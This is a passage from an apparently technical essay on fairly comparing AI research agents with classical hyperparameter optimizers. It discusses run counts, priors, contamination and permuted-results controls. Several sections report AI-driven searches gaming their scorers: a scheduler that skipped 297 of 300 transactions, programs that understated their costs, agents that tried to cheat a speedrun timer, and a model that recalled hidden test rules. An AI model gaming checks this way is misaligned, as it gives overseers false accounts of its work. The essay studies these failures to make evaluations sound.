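A researcher who ran each system once would typically have ranked EvoX last, while one who ran each 40 times would have ranked it first. But only 40 runs existed, so the figure for 40 runs comes from a single program, and the October paper gives reason to doubt that program. Cloudcast's scorer calculates the bill partly from data that the program supplies, so a program can understate its cost. One program that did so had the top score among the EvoX runs. When the team removed it, EvoX's lead over independent sampling at equal tokens fell from 8 to 5 percent, the same as AdaEvolve's. The two papers used the same model, systems and numbers of runs, so the 1.82 probably came from this program or a similar one.

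The ranking also reverses on the Heilbronn problem. This reversal is smaller but more trustworthy, because the scorer checks the output properly. AdaEvolve led by 3 percent with one run, while EvoX led by 0.7 percent with 40 runs.

Reversals like this can happen without any exploit when one method's scores vary more than another's. On *autoresearch*, where lower is better, TPE averaged 0.9768 with a standard deviation of 0.0019, and CMA-ES averaged 0.9785 with a standard deviation of 0.0036. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. The expected best is then 0.9739 for TPE and 0.9730 for CMA-ES, so CMA-ES is ahead despite its worse average. With these figures, CMA-ES moves ahead at about four runs, although standard deviations estimated from three runs are too rough to trust. An evaluator should report the average if users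 will run a method once, and the expected best of k runs if they will run it k times.

The best division of the budget also varied. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. At least for EvoX, almost any division would do about as well as the best one, because its expected score on PRISM was 26.254 with one run and 26.256 with the best of 40.

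### The scheduler that placed 3 of 300 transactions

The September paper's most striking score came from scheduling three workloads of 100 database transactions each. The score is 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the total time the schedules take. The best EvoX program scored 4,386 with a makespan of 227, while the best AdaEvolve program scored 21,277 with a makespan of 46.

The AdaEvolve program scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. The scorer accepted this because it only checked whether the returned list was a valid ordering of the transactions in it, not whether the list covered the full workload. A list with one entry always passes that check. The best OpenEvolve program used the same gap, dropping about 45 transactions from one workload and completing the other two. It scored 4,973, ahead of the best EvoX program, which ranked last even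 though it was the only one to schedule every transaction.

In September, Oved and colleagues kept these scores so their results would be comparable with earlier work, and disclosed the exploit. In October they reran the programs and counted the transactions. AdaEvolve's result at equal tokens fell from 5.06 times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the exploit. One run picked at random from the 40 has a 5 percent chance of including it. The chance rises to 15 percent for three runs, 44 percent for ten and 100 percent for all 40. Taking the best score favours exploits even more than it favours lucky noise. Noise may add a few percent to a score, but a program that skips the work can multiply it, so a single exploit is enough to win.

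Averaging the runs would not have removed the problem, because AdaEvolve also ranked first on the expected score of a single run, at 4,766 against 4,255 for EvoX. If both exploits scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would have put it last.

An evolutionary search also spreads exploits, because a program with a very high score becomes the parent of further programs, which inherit the trick. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Independent samples can also contain exploits, but they don't pass them on. TPE would not have found this exploit by tuning numbers in a scheduler that always places every transaction. A faulty scorer is therefore likely to help an agent that rewrites code more than an optimizer that searches a fixed space.

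Other scorers also had gaps. In 22 of 120 runs on PRISM, the best program failed a check of how much work it had done, and the scorer would accept a program that answered only 2 percent of requests. The team excluded these programs by requiring a minimum success rate. The two mathematical tasks had no such failures because their scorers check the whole output.

Rechecking every candidate would be slow and unnecessary. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and reran a program only if it would have beaten the best valid score so far. That took about six reruns per run instead of 200. Rerunning the programs that understated bills on Cloudcast only reproduced the false price, so the team had to compare the programs' data with the real network.

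METR tried to prevent such problems in the speedrun by keeping the timer and the loss calculation in files that the agents could not edit, a protection it added after agents tried to cheat in earlier versions. Some of the agents' later changes were still brittle, such as skipping part of the training once the loss came very close to the target, and the speedrun's maintainer would have rejected them. He estimated that about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's came from changes he would accept.

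### How many runs a comparison needs

Even a fair budget and a sound scorer leave the question of luck. The number of runs per method depends on how much the results vary and on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. A standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods and d is the true difference. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80 percent power.

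For TPE and the Opus 4.6 code editor on *autoresearch*, the original standard deviations were 0.0019 and 0.0027, and their squares add up to 0.0000109. Detecting a difference of 0.003, about a fifth of TPE's improvement on the starting configuration, takes 7.84 × 0.0000109/0.000009 ≈ 9.5, or 10 runs per method. Detecting a difference of 0.001 takes 86 runs per method, because a difference one-third as large needs nine times as many runs.

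With the original three runs per method, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.0053 or more, which is over a third of TPE's total improvement.

Ten runs of each method at 24 hours per run take 480 chip hours, or about $1,200 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for an H100. Running each method 86 times would cost about $10,300. Neither figure includes the cost of the agent's tokens. The run counts could also be far too low, because the deviations used to estimate them come from only three runs each. If the true deviations are 50% larger, the required runs per method rise from 10 and 86 to 22 and 193.

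Measuring a search's winning configuration again shows whether it is as good as it first looked. METR took at least 40 measurements of every solution that appeared to make progress, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. But to learn how often the method would find another configuration as good, the evaluator has to repeat the whole search from the beginning.

Sharing baseline runs can save researchers from repeating them. Gupta and colleagues promised to release their baseline runs as a shared pool for each combination of model and problem. To test a new harness, they compare the best of its five runs with the best of five baseline runs drawn at random from the pool, and repeat the draw 100,000 times. The share of draws in which the baseline does at least as well estimates the probability of getting a result as good as the harness's by luck.

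With a pool like this for TPE on *autoresearch*, nobody would have to repeat the TPE runs for each new agent. If the pool held 100 TPE runs, the formula gives 7 agent runs instead of 10 to detect a difference of 0.003. The pool would have a one-time cost of about $6,000 in chip time.

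## What each side knows before the first trial

Two searches with the same budget are still unequal if one begins with better information. Before its first experiment, a research agent can draw on its starting configuration, the facts in its prompt, the ranges people have set, and whatever its language model learned in training. A classical optimizer usually gets only the starting configuration and the ranges.

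On *autoresearch*, Ferreira and colleagues started every method from Karpathy's configuration, but the prompts gave the language models an advantage. They described the script's model (a GPT-2-sized transformer trained on web text), its training algorithms, and the available memory, and included a warning that oversized configurations would crash. TPE could only find the memory limit by trying configurations that exceeded it.

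The search ranges also reflect human knowledge. A parser picked the 14 settings, but people chose the range for each. For the learning rate of the weight matrices, they chose 0.005 to 0.2. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of that range is about 0.032, close to Karpathy's own value of 0.04, so even a random draw benefits from what people already knew.

### A lead that came from the default

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, a June 2026 paper by Carson Rodrigues and three colleagues, traces the source of an agent's early lead. The agent reads a description of a dataset, the best configuration so far and the history of trials, then proposes the next configuration. In the main test, the agent was Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model. It had to choose one of four standard model types, such as a random forest, and set its hyperparameters.

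The test used eight public tabular classification datasets, with five runs on each. The search score was average accuracy in three-fold cross-validation, which trains on two-thirds of the training data and scores on the remaining third, using each third for scoring once. The team kept 30 percent of each dataset out of the search for a final check. The advisor had 12 trials, while random search, TPE and Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process had 40 each. The fourth baseline, successive halving, scores most configurations on only part of the data, so it does not appear in this comparison by number of trials.

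| Best cross-validation accuracy after | 1 trial | 3 trials | 5 trials | 12 trials | 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor (Claude Haiku) | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.1% | – |
| Random search | 83.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Gaussian process | 86.3% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

The advisor's lead of 2 to 5 points after one trial comes from a fixed default, not from the model's knowledge of machine learning. The program always scores this default, a random forest of 100 trees, before it calls the model, so the 88.7 percent is the default's score. Over the 12 trials, the model's own proposals added 0.40 points in cross-validation but nothing on the held-out data (−0.01 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.22 to 0.19).

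Rodrigues and colleagues then gave random search the same default. This needed no new runs because random draws don't depend on earlier results. The new score is the better of the default and the best draw so far. The advisor led by 0.20 points after two trials, the two were level after five, and random search led by 0.37 after 12. The same calculation puts TPE and the Gaussian process about half a point ahead of the advisor after 12 trials, but it is only approximate for these methods, since a good first result would have changed what they tried next.

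Results on one dataset, vehicle, differed from the rest. Random search reached 82.4 percent on its held-out data and TPE 81.4, while the default scored 73.5 and the advisor 73.3. The advisor proposed only sensible configurations close to the default, and its cross-validation score did not improve when it had 40 trials instead of 12. Prior knowledge was a handicap here because it led the model away from the best configurations.

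The vehicle dataset also accounts for most of the gap in held-out accuracy. TPE beat the advisor by an average of 1.18 points over all eight datasets, but by only 0.20 without vehicle, which could be chance. On the other seven, the untuned default did about as well as 40 trials of TPE. Tasks with so little to gain from tuning can't show which method searches better.

The choice of advisor also matters. When the team repeated the test with seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max moved away from the default on vehicle and reached 82.0 percent. The other five, including GPT-5-chat, did not. Rodrigues and colleagues recommend giving classical search a good default instead of paying for a language model, and their data support that for Haiku. The case is weaker for Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 89.9 percent in cross-validation after six proposals, slightly ahead of the 89.7 or so that TPE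 with the default would have averaged after 12 trials. That small lead is probably due mostly to vehicle.

All of these are small tabular problems on which models train in seconds or minutes. The study did not cover deep networks, where each trial takes a lot of compute and a good start matters most.

### Why knowledge may belong in the test

Much of what makes a researcher good is knowledge, which is a reason not to strip out the model's knowledge in a fair test. Many users of Adam, a common training algorithm, know that its best learning rate is often near 0.001, and somebody who knows this can skip a sweep that would take a beginner a day. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022) write in *πBO* that practitioners prefer tuning by hand to Bayesian optimization partly because Bayesian optimization neglects such knowledge. They add that deep-learning projects typically train fewer than 50 full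 models, which leaves little room to rediscover what researchers already know.

Hiding what the data means can also remove most of a model's ability. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to classify rows of a table after seeing 20 examples. When they removed the column names and rescaled the numbers, the models still beat chance, but they struggled as the number of columns grew and needed more examples than ordinary statistical methods. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the models' good results on unfamiliar datasets came largely from knowing what the columns meant. These models are old, but the test illustrates how an evaluator who hides the names ends up measuring pure statistical learning, which no laboratory would ask an agent to rely on.

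*HapBO* gives an idea of how much a newer model knows before any trial. It described 40 tuning tasks to Qwen3.5-122B and asked for its single best guess on each. Scores were scaled so that a random configuration averages 0 and the best one gets 100. Qwen's guesses averaged 60, and Claude Opus's averaged 76.

Knowledge that a model learned in training should count as part of its ability, but defaults that a developer wrote into the program should be credited to the developer, as should a prompt full of hints like the ones that changed ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing results.

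### How classical optimizers can carry knowledge

Comparisons usually pit a language model with prior knowledge against an optimizer with none, but optimizers can be given prior knowledge too. Ferreira and colleagues left out methods that carry over knowledge from earlier tasks because they wanted to see how well each optimizer learns from scratch, although their language models did have prior knowledge.

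The simplest way to give an optimizer prior knowledge is to start it with the configurations that worked best on similar past datasets. To find those datasets, an engineer describes each dataset by a list of numbers called meta-features and picks the ones whose lists are closest to the new dataset's. *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) reports that a version with 46 meta-features significantly improved two optimizers, one of them SMAC, on 57 datasets. According to *Meta-Learning* (2018), the automatic machine-learning package auto-sklearn uses the same idea very effectively.

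An optimizer can also reuse statistical models from past tuning runs, as well as starting points. In *Scalable Meta-Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, Feurer, Letham and Bakshy (2018) combine the models from every past run, giving more weight to those that predict the new task well. This substantially shortened searches on benchmark problems and on a computer-vision system in use at Facebook. The weights matter because old results can mislead the optimizer, a problem that *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022) calls negative transfer.

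πBO needs no past runs, only a belief. The user writes down a function π(x) that is high where the best configuration probably lies. The optimizer then picks the x with the highest value of

EI(x) · π(x)^(β/n),

where EI is expected improvement, n is the number of the current trial and β sets how strongly the user trusts the belief. As n grows, the exponent shrinks towards 0 and π(x)^(β/n) towards 1, so the data gradually take over.

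Suppose two candidates have expected improvements of 0.0011 and 0.0015, and the user thinks the first is four times as likely to be the best. Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the number of trials, which is 5 for a search of 50. At trial 5 the exponent is 1, so the first candidate's value is multiplied by 4 relative to the second's, and the first is chosen by 0.0044 to 0.0015. At trial 50 the exponent is 0.1 and the factor is 4^0.1 ≈ 1.15, so the second is chosen by 0.0015 to 0.0013. If the expected improvements stayed the same, the choice would switch at trial 23.

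In two deep-learning tests, Hvarfner and colleagues centred the belief on the default settings in the public code. On a small image-classification task, πBO needed four trials to beat the result that ordinary Bayesian optimization reached in 50, a 12.5-fold speedup. On a microscope-image task, the speedup was 2.5-fold. The people who wrote the code had chosen those defaults through earlier tuning, so part of the speedup comes from someone else's search, as with the advisor's 88.7 percent.

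A wrong belief slows the search but does not ruin it. In tests that deliberately placed the belief in the worst region of several problems, πBO recovered to about the level of an optimizer given no belief. Another optimizer, which started at the point the belief favoured most and then ignored the belief, often failed to improve much on its first few trials. An evaluator should therefore at least give a classical method the same starting configuration as the agent, though this may still underestimate the method.

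The belief can also come from a language model. *HapBO* has the model write it down once, using about 15,000 tokens, and then runs ordinary Bayesian optimization with no further calls. Its formula, slightly different from πBO's, multiplies expected improvement by (1 − α) + α·π(x), where α is the level of trust and never exceeds 0.9. The factor is therefore always at least 0.1, so the belief never rules a region out. On the 40 tuning tasks, with 16 trials each, the best configuration found was on average 0.0026 short of the optimum, compared with 0.0092 for the same optimizer without the belief and 0.0074 for LLAMBO, which used nearly 80,000 tokens per trial.

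In *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs*, Karagözlü, Sonker and colleagues (2026) got much better results by asking a model where the best configuration probably lies than by asking it to predict each candidate's score. They use πBO with this belief about location as a baseline, to separate what a model knew beforehand from what it gains during the run. Most comparisons of agents lack this control. An agent that beats plain Bayesian optimization but only matches this baseline may owe its whole lead to what it knew at the start.

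### When the knowledge is the answer

Knowing that learning rates near 0.001 tend to work is expertise. But if a model recalls the settings that a particular script used to reach its record, the score measures memorization. Test material that has entered a model's training data is usually called contamination.

An AI agent is especially likely to know good settings for a popular training script before its first trial, since people publish their best ones. In the NanoGPT speedrun, anybody can read the code behind earlier records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents working for two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the training algorithm, its schedule and a few related settings. The goal is to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. After the two agents had completed about 10,000 runs, Claude Opus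 4.7 held the record with 2,930 steps, ahead of the human record of 2,990. It had built on methods that people had recently posted. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

The agents built on public records, but human contestants do too, so this is not cheating. Nobody has tested how people would do under the novelty rule. Still, the record shows that the agents were good at combining and tuning published methods, and TPE could also do some of that if somebody turned the same methods into a list of options.

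There is strong recent evidence of contamination elsewhere. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models' scores on 89 coding tasks with their scores on slightly modified versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. The modified tasks might just be harder, but that would not easily explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions for a musical harmony task, included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden tests. While solving tasks normally, it stated rules found only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

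Memorization is less worrying for hyperparameter tuning. Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reproduce two classic datasets, Iris and Wine, in full. They also found that slightly changing the numbers in familiar datasets and reformatting them, for example by renaming columns, lowered the models' accuracy by 6 points on average. The same changes made no difference on datasets released after training. However, a model that remembers a table's rows doesn't necessarily remember which settings work best on it. *HapBO* checked 400 guesses on its 40 tasks for memory of the best settings and found none. Its test counts only cases where the model's written reasoning names the benchmark and states the optimum, so it would miss recall that the model didn't write down. When the prompt did name a well-known mathematical test function, the model gave the exact optimum every time.

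On a newly made task, a model can't have memorized the answer, but it can still use its general expertise. The same team made such a task by designing a small image network and training all 750 combinations of four settings. *HapBO* still did best on the resulting table, and ordinary Bayesian optimization clearly trailed, so the model's general knowledge was useful by itself. TasteVal's secret tasks serve the same purpose.

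Karagözlü and colleagues disguised old problems instead of writing new ones. They took standard test functions, shuffled and mirrored the axes, and called the inputs param_0, param_1 and so on. This keeps the landscape the same for a Gaussian process but makes a remembered optimum useless to a language model. Disguising a problem takes much less work than making a new task, but on a tuning problem it would also hide what the settings mean, so the model couldn't use its expertise.

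New tasks don't stay new for long. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that copies spread quickly through code repositories and forums, and that even benchmarks with restricted access can end up in training data. Agents with web access may also find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that some of these agents' strong results come from answers they looked up this way, and proposes that all agents search the same closed collection of documents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) says the risk is greatest for tests that ask an agent to reproduce or rediscover published findings, because those findings are very likely in the training data. It favours tests built after the model's training has ended.

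### What "well-tuned" should require

Papers often say that they compared an agent with a well-tuned optimizer without saying what that means. Given the results above, it should mean at least the following:

- The optimizer starts from the same configuration as the agent, and that configuration counts as the first trial for both.
- The optimizer gets the facts in the agent's prompt in a form it can use. A hint about learning rates becomes a belief π(x), and a memory limit becomes a rule that rejects oversized models before they run.
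- Somebody who has not seen the agent's results sets the ranges. If the best trials pile up at the edge of a range, it was too narrow and the search needs repeating.
- The optimizer's own settings suit the budget. In the tabular study, TPE and the Gaussian process drew their first ten trials at random, as their package does by default. That is harmless in a search of 300 trials, but in a search of 12 it leaves two for the statistical model.
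- The evaluator chooses the optimizer and its settings on other tasks, not on the one in the test.
- If the agent's model has probably seen public results for the task, the optimizer gets them too, as past data or starting points.

The evaluator should also run the same optimizer without the extra knowledge. On the 40 tuning tasks, the uninformed version ended 0.0092 short of the optimum and the informed version 0.0026 short. An agent that ended 0.0050 short would beat the uninformed version but lose to the informed one, and a reader who saw only the comparison with the uninformed version would conclude that the agent was better at searching.

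A baseline should get only limited human help. Someone who spends a week choosing its search ranges and prior beliefs has done part of the research, so the baseline's score partly measures that person's work. A reasonable rule is to spend about as many hours setting up the optimizer as the developers spent on the agent's prompt and program, and to publish both figures.

By this standard, the classical side of the *autoresearch* comparison had too little information. TPE had the same starting point as the agents and sensible ranges, but no prior over good settings and no warning about memory. It still tied with the Opus 4.6 code editor, so an informed TPE might well have beaten it.

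## Testing whether an agent learns from its experiments

An agent can find a good solution through prior knowledge and persistence alone. If each of a hundred proposals has some chance of being good, the best one will probably score well even if the agent never reads a result. An evaluator can test whether the agent also uses earlier results to choose later proposals.

Suppose the evaluator changes only the scores in an agent's history and keeps the configurations the same. If the agent is doing brute search, its next proposal stays the same, apart from chance. If it is learning, its next proposal changes, and proposals based on true scores do better than those based on false ones. Both conditions are necessary, because an agent can respond to every result and still respond badly.

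A high final score does not show whether either condition holds. In *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek V4 Pro chose 12 settings for adapting a neural network to new physics equations. With 20 trials per search, it beat random search in all 36 matched runs and TPE in 35. But its typical first proposal, made before there were any scores, already beat 91.7 percent of random configurations, so prior knowledge could account for much of the lead.

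To test whether the scores affected the model's proposals, Chan and Mora Jimenez took logged decisions from 18 of the searches, shuffled the scores among the configurations already tried, and asked the model for its next proposal again. As a control, they left the scores in place but rewrote them in scientific notation. Compared with the control, shuffling changed the proposal by about as much as switching one of the 12 settings to a different option. One setting, the number of steps ahead that the network trains on, changed in 49.6 percent of proposals after shuffling, compared with 14.4 percent when the model got the same prompt again.

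This replay trains no networks, so it takes little compute but tests only the first condition. The model's proposals depended on the scores, but nobody ran the new proposals to see whether they were worse.

### The permuted-results test

Testing the second condition requires running whole searches on false results. Gupta and colleagues, who designed the hybrid method for finding genes, did this in 2025 with BioDiscoveryAgent, a language-model agent that plans gene experiments. They used the same tasks and budget as for the hybrid. After each round, the agent normally sees the measured effects and which genes were hits. In the permuted version, it sees each gene paired with another gene's result. The prompt looks the same and contains as many hits, but the results no longer give any information about individual genes.

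The table shows the number of hits after five rounds, averaged over five runs. The classical methods used embeddings from the small language models, so both had the same information about which genes are alike.

| Method | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, true results | 39.4 | 44.0 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 43.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, permuted | 37.0 | 51.0 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 45.0 | 39.1 |
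| Qwen 2 7B, true results | 33.2 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B, permuted | 29.0 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 24.2 | 35.4 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true results | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, permuted | 57.6 | 79.4 | 42.0 | 33.8 | 57.6 | 54.1 |
| Linear UCB, Llama embeddings | 35.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| Linear UCB, Qwen embeddings | 93.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 54.0 |
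| Gaussian process | 147.8 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.1 |

True results led to more hits in only 6 of the 15 comparisons, and all three models averaged slightly more hits when given false results. Claude found far more hits than the two small models even when given false results, so its advantage came from what it already knew about genes.

The classical methods check that there was something to learn. Linear UCB beat the Qwen agent on all five datasets using Qwen's own embeddings, so the results contained usable information that the agent did not exploit. The Gaussian process is weaker evidence because its high average depends on IL2, and it found fewer hits than the Llama agent on three of the other four datasets. Claude roughly matched the classical methods in this table, although linear UCB averaged 84 hits in the team's hybrid comparison, where it used different embeddings.

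### Repeats with newer models

In March 2026, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at the biotech company Owkin repeated the test with newer models and got the opposite result (*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*). They used a dataset of about 8,000 gene knockouts, and the agent had to find the genes that change a particular feature of a cell's appearance under the microscope. It picked 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The team tested ten features with ten runs each.

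| Average hits | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shown no results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Agent shown permuted results | not run | 18.4 |
| Agent shown true results | 21.8 | 29.3 |

Random selection found 11.0 hits and a Gaussian process found 19.5. True results added 8.9 hits for Sonnet 4.6, and the advantage grew from round to round, as one would expect from learning. Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7, which is within the noise. When it was shown results, 45 percent of its picks were genes that were not available, compared with 9 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and the program replaced them with random ones. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have drawn some of the right conclusions but been unable to act on them.

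The agent's program also did some of the analysis, counting the first letters of the hit genes' names and putting the most common ones in the prompt. Related genes often have similar names, so a few lines of code could have used the same hint to choose other genes to test. Wainrib and colleagues did not run that control, and they describe their Gaussian process as deliberately conservative. The study shows that the whole system learned from its results, but not how much of that learning came from the model's own reasoning.

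Other recent models behave like Sonnet 4.6. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) withheld the hit labels instead of permuting them, and every language model they tested found fewer hits without the labels. But a small network they trained on 1,349 earlier gene screens gained considerably more from the labels and beat all the language models working alone. *AgentHPOBench*, which tests hyperparameter tuning, found that Qwen3-32B scored lower in all seven task categories when it could not see intermediate results.

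Redko and colleagues tested how well models use their results by giving them ten random points on an unknown function and asking for the next ones. The next proposal was always closer to the best point so far than to the most recent one. The models were therefore responding to the scores, but a hill climb does the same. On 100 problems based on physical systems, where good solutions are isolated, DeepSeek V4 Pro explored 14 percent of the space, while CMA-ES explored 71 percent and won on 60 of the problems.

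An agent may also gain little from seeing results repeatedly instead of once. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) had Claude Opus 5 manage a statistical model that predicts which mutations improve a protein. Each search started with measurements of 96 variants and added 96 more in each of six rounds. Opus could change the statistical model and the rule for choosing which variants to measure next.

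| Arm | Share of top variants recovered |
|---|---|
| No changes, random measurements | 0.349 |
| Random changes | 0.359 |
| No changes, standard optimistic selection rule | 0.383 |
| Opus 5, one recommendation in the first round | 0.390 |
| Opus 5, new results every round | 0.391 |

On average across 36 protein datasets, a single recommendation did as well as six rounds of feedback, and a fixed rule came close to both. On the study's main measure, how well the statistical model ranked unseen variants, Opus with full control did not detectably beat random changes. The random changes were a strong control because they had to pass the same filter as Opus's, which rejected any change to the statistical model that did not improve its cross-validated score. Such a filter uses the experimental results to select changes, even when the changes were proposed without using those results.

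*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to ordinary machine-learning research. Agents edited the training code for a language model limited to 16 megabytes. With a shared record of past edits, scores and failures, they lowered the validation bits-per-byte by 0.73 percent in 200 trials and found 16 successive improvements. Without the record, they lowered it by 0.33 percent and found three. The record apparently accounts for more than half of the gain, but the team ran each condition only once. Removing the record also hid which edits the agents had already tried, so they may have wasted trials on repeats. A permuted record would have separated the effect of avoiding repeats from that of learning from past results.

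### A year in a simulated greenhouse

In all of these studies, the agent gets its results before it has to make the next decision. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests agents on experiments that take half a year and cannot be undone. An agent runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for one year. Each experiment grows a crop for 180 days under six fixed settings, such as the day temperature and the hours of extra light. The agent learns the profit only at harvest, but it can read the climate, growth and energy use while the crop grows. It can also abandon a crop, or plant empty compartments up to day 183. At the end it recommends one combination of settings, which a hidden evaluator scores in weather the agent has not seen.

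Ding and Feng registered their main tests in advance and ran them on 48 new sites, which differed in crop variety, building and prices. They used three cheap language models. The classical method was Bayesian optimization that started from a standard grower's setting and searched near the best settings tried so far. Scores are profits in euros per square metre.

| Method | Before any experiment | After a year, harvest results only | After a year, with mid-season measurements |
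|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 29.34 | 34.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 30.38 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 29.24 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.31 | 28.02 |

With mid-season measurements, the models finished 4.0 to 5.6 euros below the optimizer. They started from worse settings and also gained less during the year, 1.3 to 2.7 euros compared with the optimizer's 4.3. Of the models' gains, only DeepSeek's was statistically significant.

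To isolate the effect of the mid-season measurements, Ding and Feng split each language-model run after the first planting into one branch that could read the measurements and one that could not. In at least 94 percent of the branches with access, the model planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so the measurements never influenced what it planted next. The optimizer used them to plant two compartments at mid-season but gained nothing either. The measurements may have contained little useful information. If so, the models' failure to use them does not show that they could not learn.

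Ding and Feng also checked whether the models misread their evidence. They gave the complete records of 64 runs to the other methods and asked each for a recommendation. None did significantly better than the method that had collected the evidence, although the optimizer's procedure came close to a significant improvement, with an average gain of 0.85 euros. The models' main weakness was therefore probably where they started and what they tried.

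The comparison depends heavily on the baseline. In a pilot on eight sites, an ordinary Bayesian optimizer that did not know the standard setting scored 7.3 euros below it. The language models ended within 1.4 euros of the standard setting in the main study, so they would probably have beaten this optimizer. Before the main study, Ding and Feng replaced it with a version that started from the standard setting, and they fitted that version's statistical model to 788 simulated crops from other sites. The language models had neither advantage, and nobody has yet rerun them from the standard setting. They also did little or no explicit reasoning, and a run cost less than ten cents, so stronger models might do much better.

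### Six control arms

Each of these studies includes some of the controls needed to tell what an agent's score is due to. A full set has six arms, all with the same number of trials:

- The starting configuration alone is the zero point.
- The agent shown no results can use its knowledge and make many attempts. It sees what it has already tried, to avoid repeats, but no scores.
- The agent shown permuted results gets the usual prompt with the scores shuffled among its trials.
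- The agent shown true results is the system under test.
- A classical optimizer tunes the original settings, starting from the same configuration as the agent.
- A classical optimizer tunes the space the agent built, meaning the adjustable numbers and options in the agent's final script.

The next table shows invented results for three imaginary agents on a task like *autoresearch*. Each figure is the improvement over the starting configuration, in thousandths of a bit per byte, averaged over enough runs to have a standard error of 1. The evaluator has measured every winning configuration again to remove lucky scores. The difference between two arms has a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.4, so differences below about 3 could be chance.

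| Arm (all numbers invented) | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting configuration alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent, no results | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Agent, permuted results | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Agent, true results | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Classical optimizer, original settings | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Classical optimizer, agent's space | 9 | 9 | 16 |

Agent A learns from its experiments, since seeing the results adds 8 points (14 − 6). It also beats the optimizer by 6 points in the original search space and by 5 in the agent's own, so standard tuning does not replace what the agent does with its results.

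Agent B also beats the optimizer, by 4 points, but it scores 12 whether the results it receives are true, false or missing. Its whole gain therefore comes from prior knowledge and repeated attempts. If a paper reported only the optimizer's score and each agent's score with true results, both A and B would appear to win, and readers could not tell the two agents apart. An optimizer given B's knowledge as a prior might match B's score.

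The optimizer reaches 16 in Agent C's space, compared with 8 in the original one. The agent therefore added valuable options but searched them poorly, so a laboratory should let it write the script and use TPE for the tuning. Agent C also shows why an evaluator needs both the no-results arm and the permuted arm. The agent scores 8 points higher with true results than with permuted ones, but only 4 of those points come from true results raising the score from 6 to 10. The other 4 come from false results lowering it from 6 to 2.

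In the arm with the agent's space, the optimizer starts next to the answer if the ranges are centred on the agent's final values, so the evaluator should reset every number to its starting value and set wide ranges. The optimizer also benefits from the trials the agent used to build the space. In the example, reaching 16 took two full budgets, and the agent might have improved further with a second one.

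Results can also leak through the script the agent edits. *Autoresearch* keeps an edit only if the score fell, so an agent that sees the current script can infer which edits worked, even if the scores are hidden or permuted. In the hidden-score and permuted-score arms, the agent should always edit the original script, and the evaluator should pick the best script afterwards by the true scores.

A further arm, in which the agent analyses randomly chosen trials, can separate the skill of designing experiments from the skill of interpreting them. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in games, submitting the initial design unchanged scored 49.0 percent and submitting random designs scored 52.0 percent. Language models that analysed ten random trials before submitting a design averaged 57.5 percent. Models that choose their own trials have to beat 57.5 percent to show that their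 choice of experiments helps.

### Where the test can mislead

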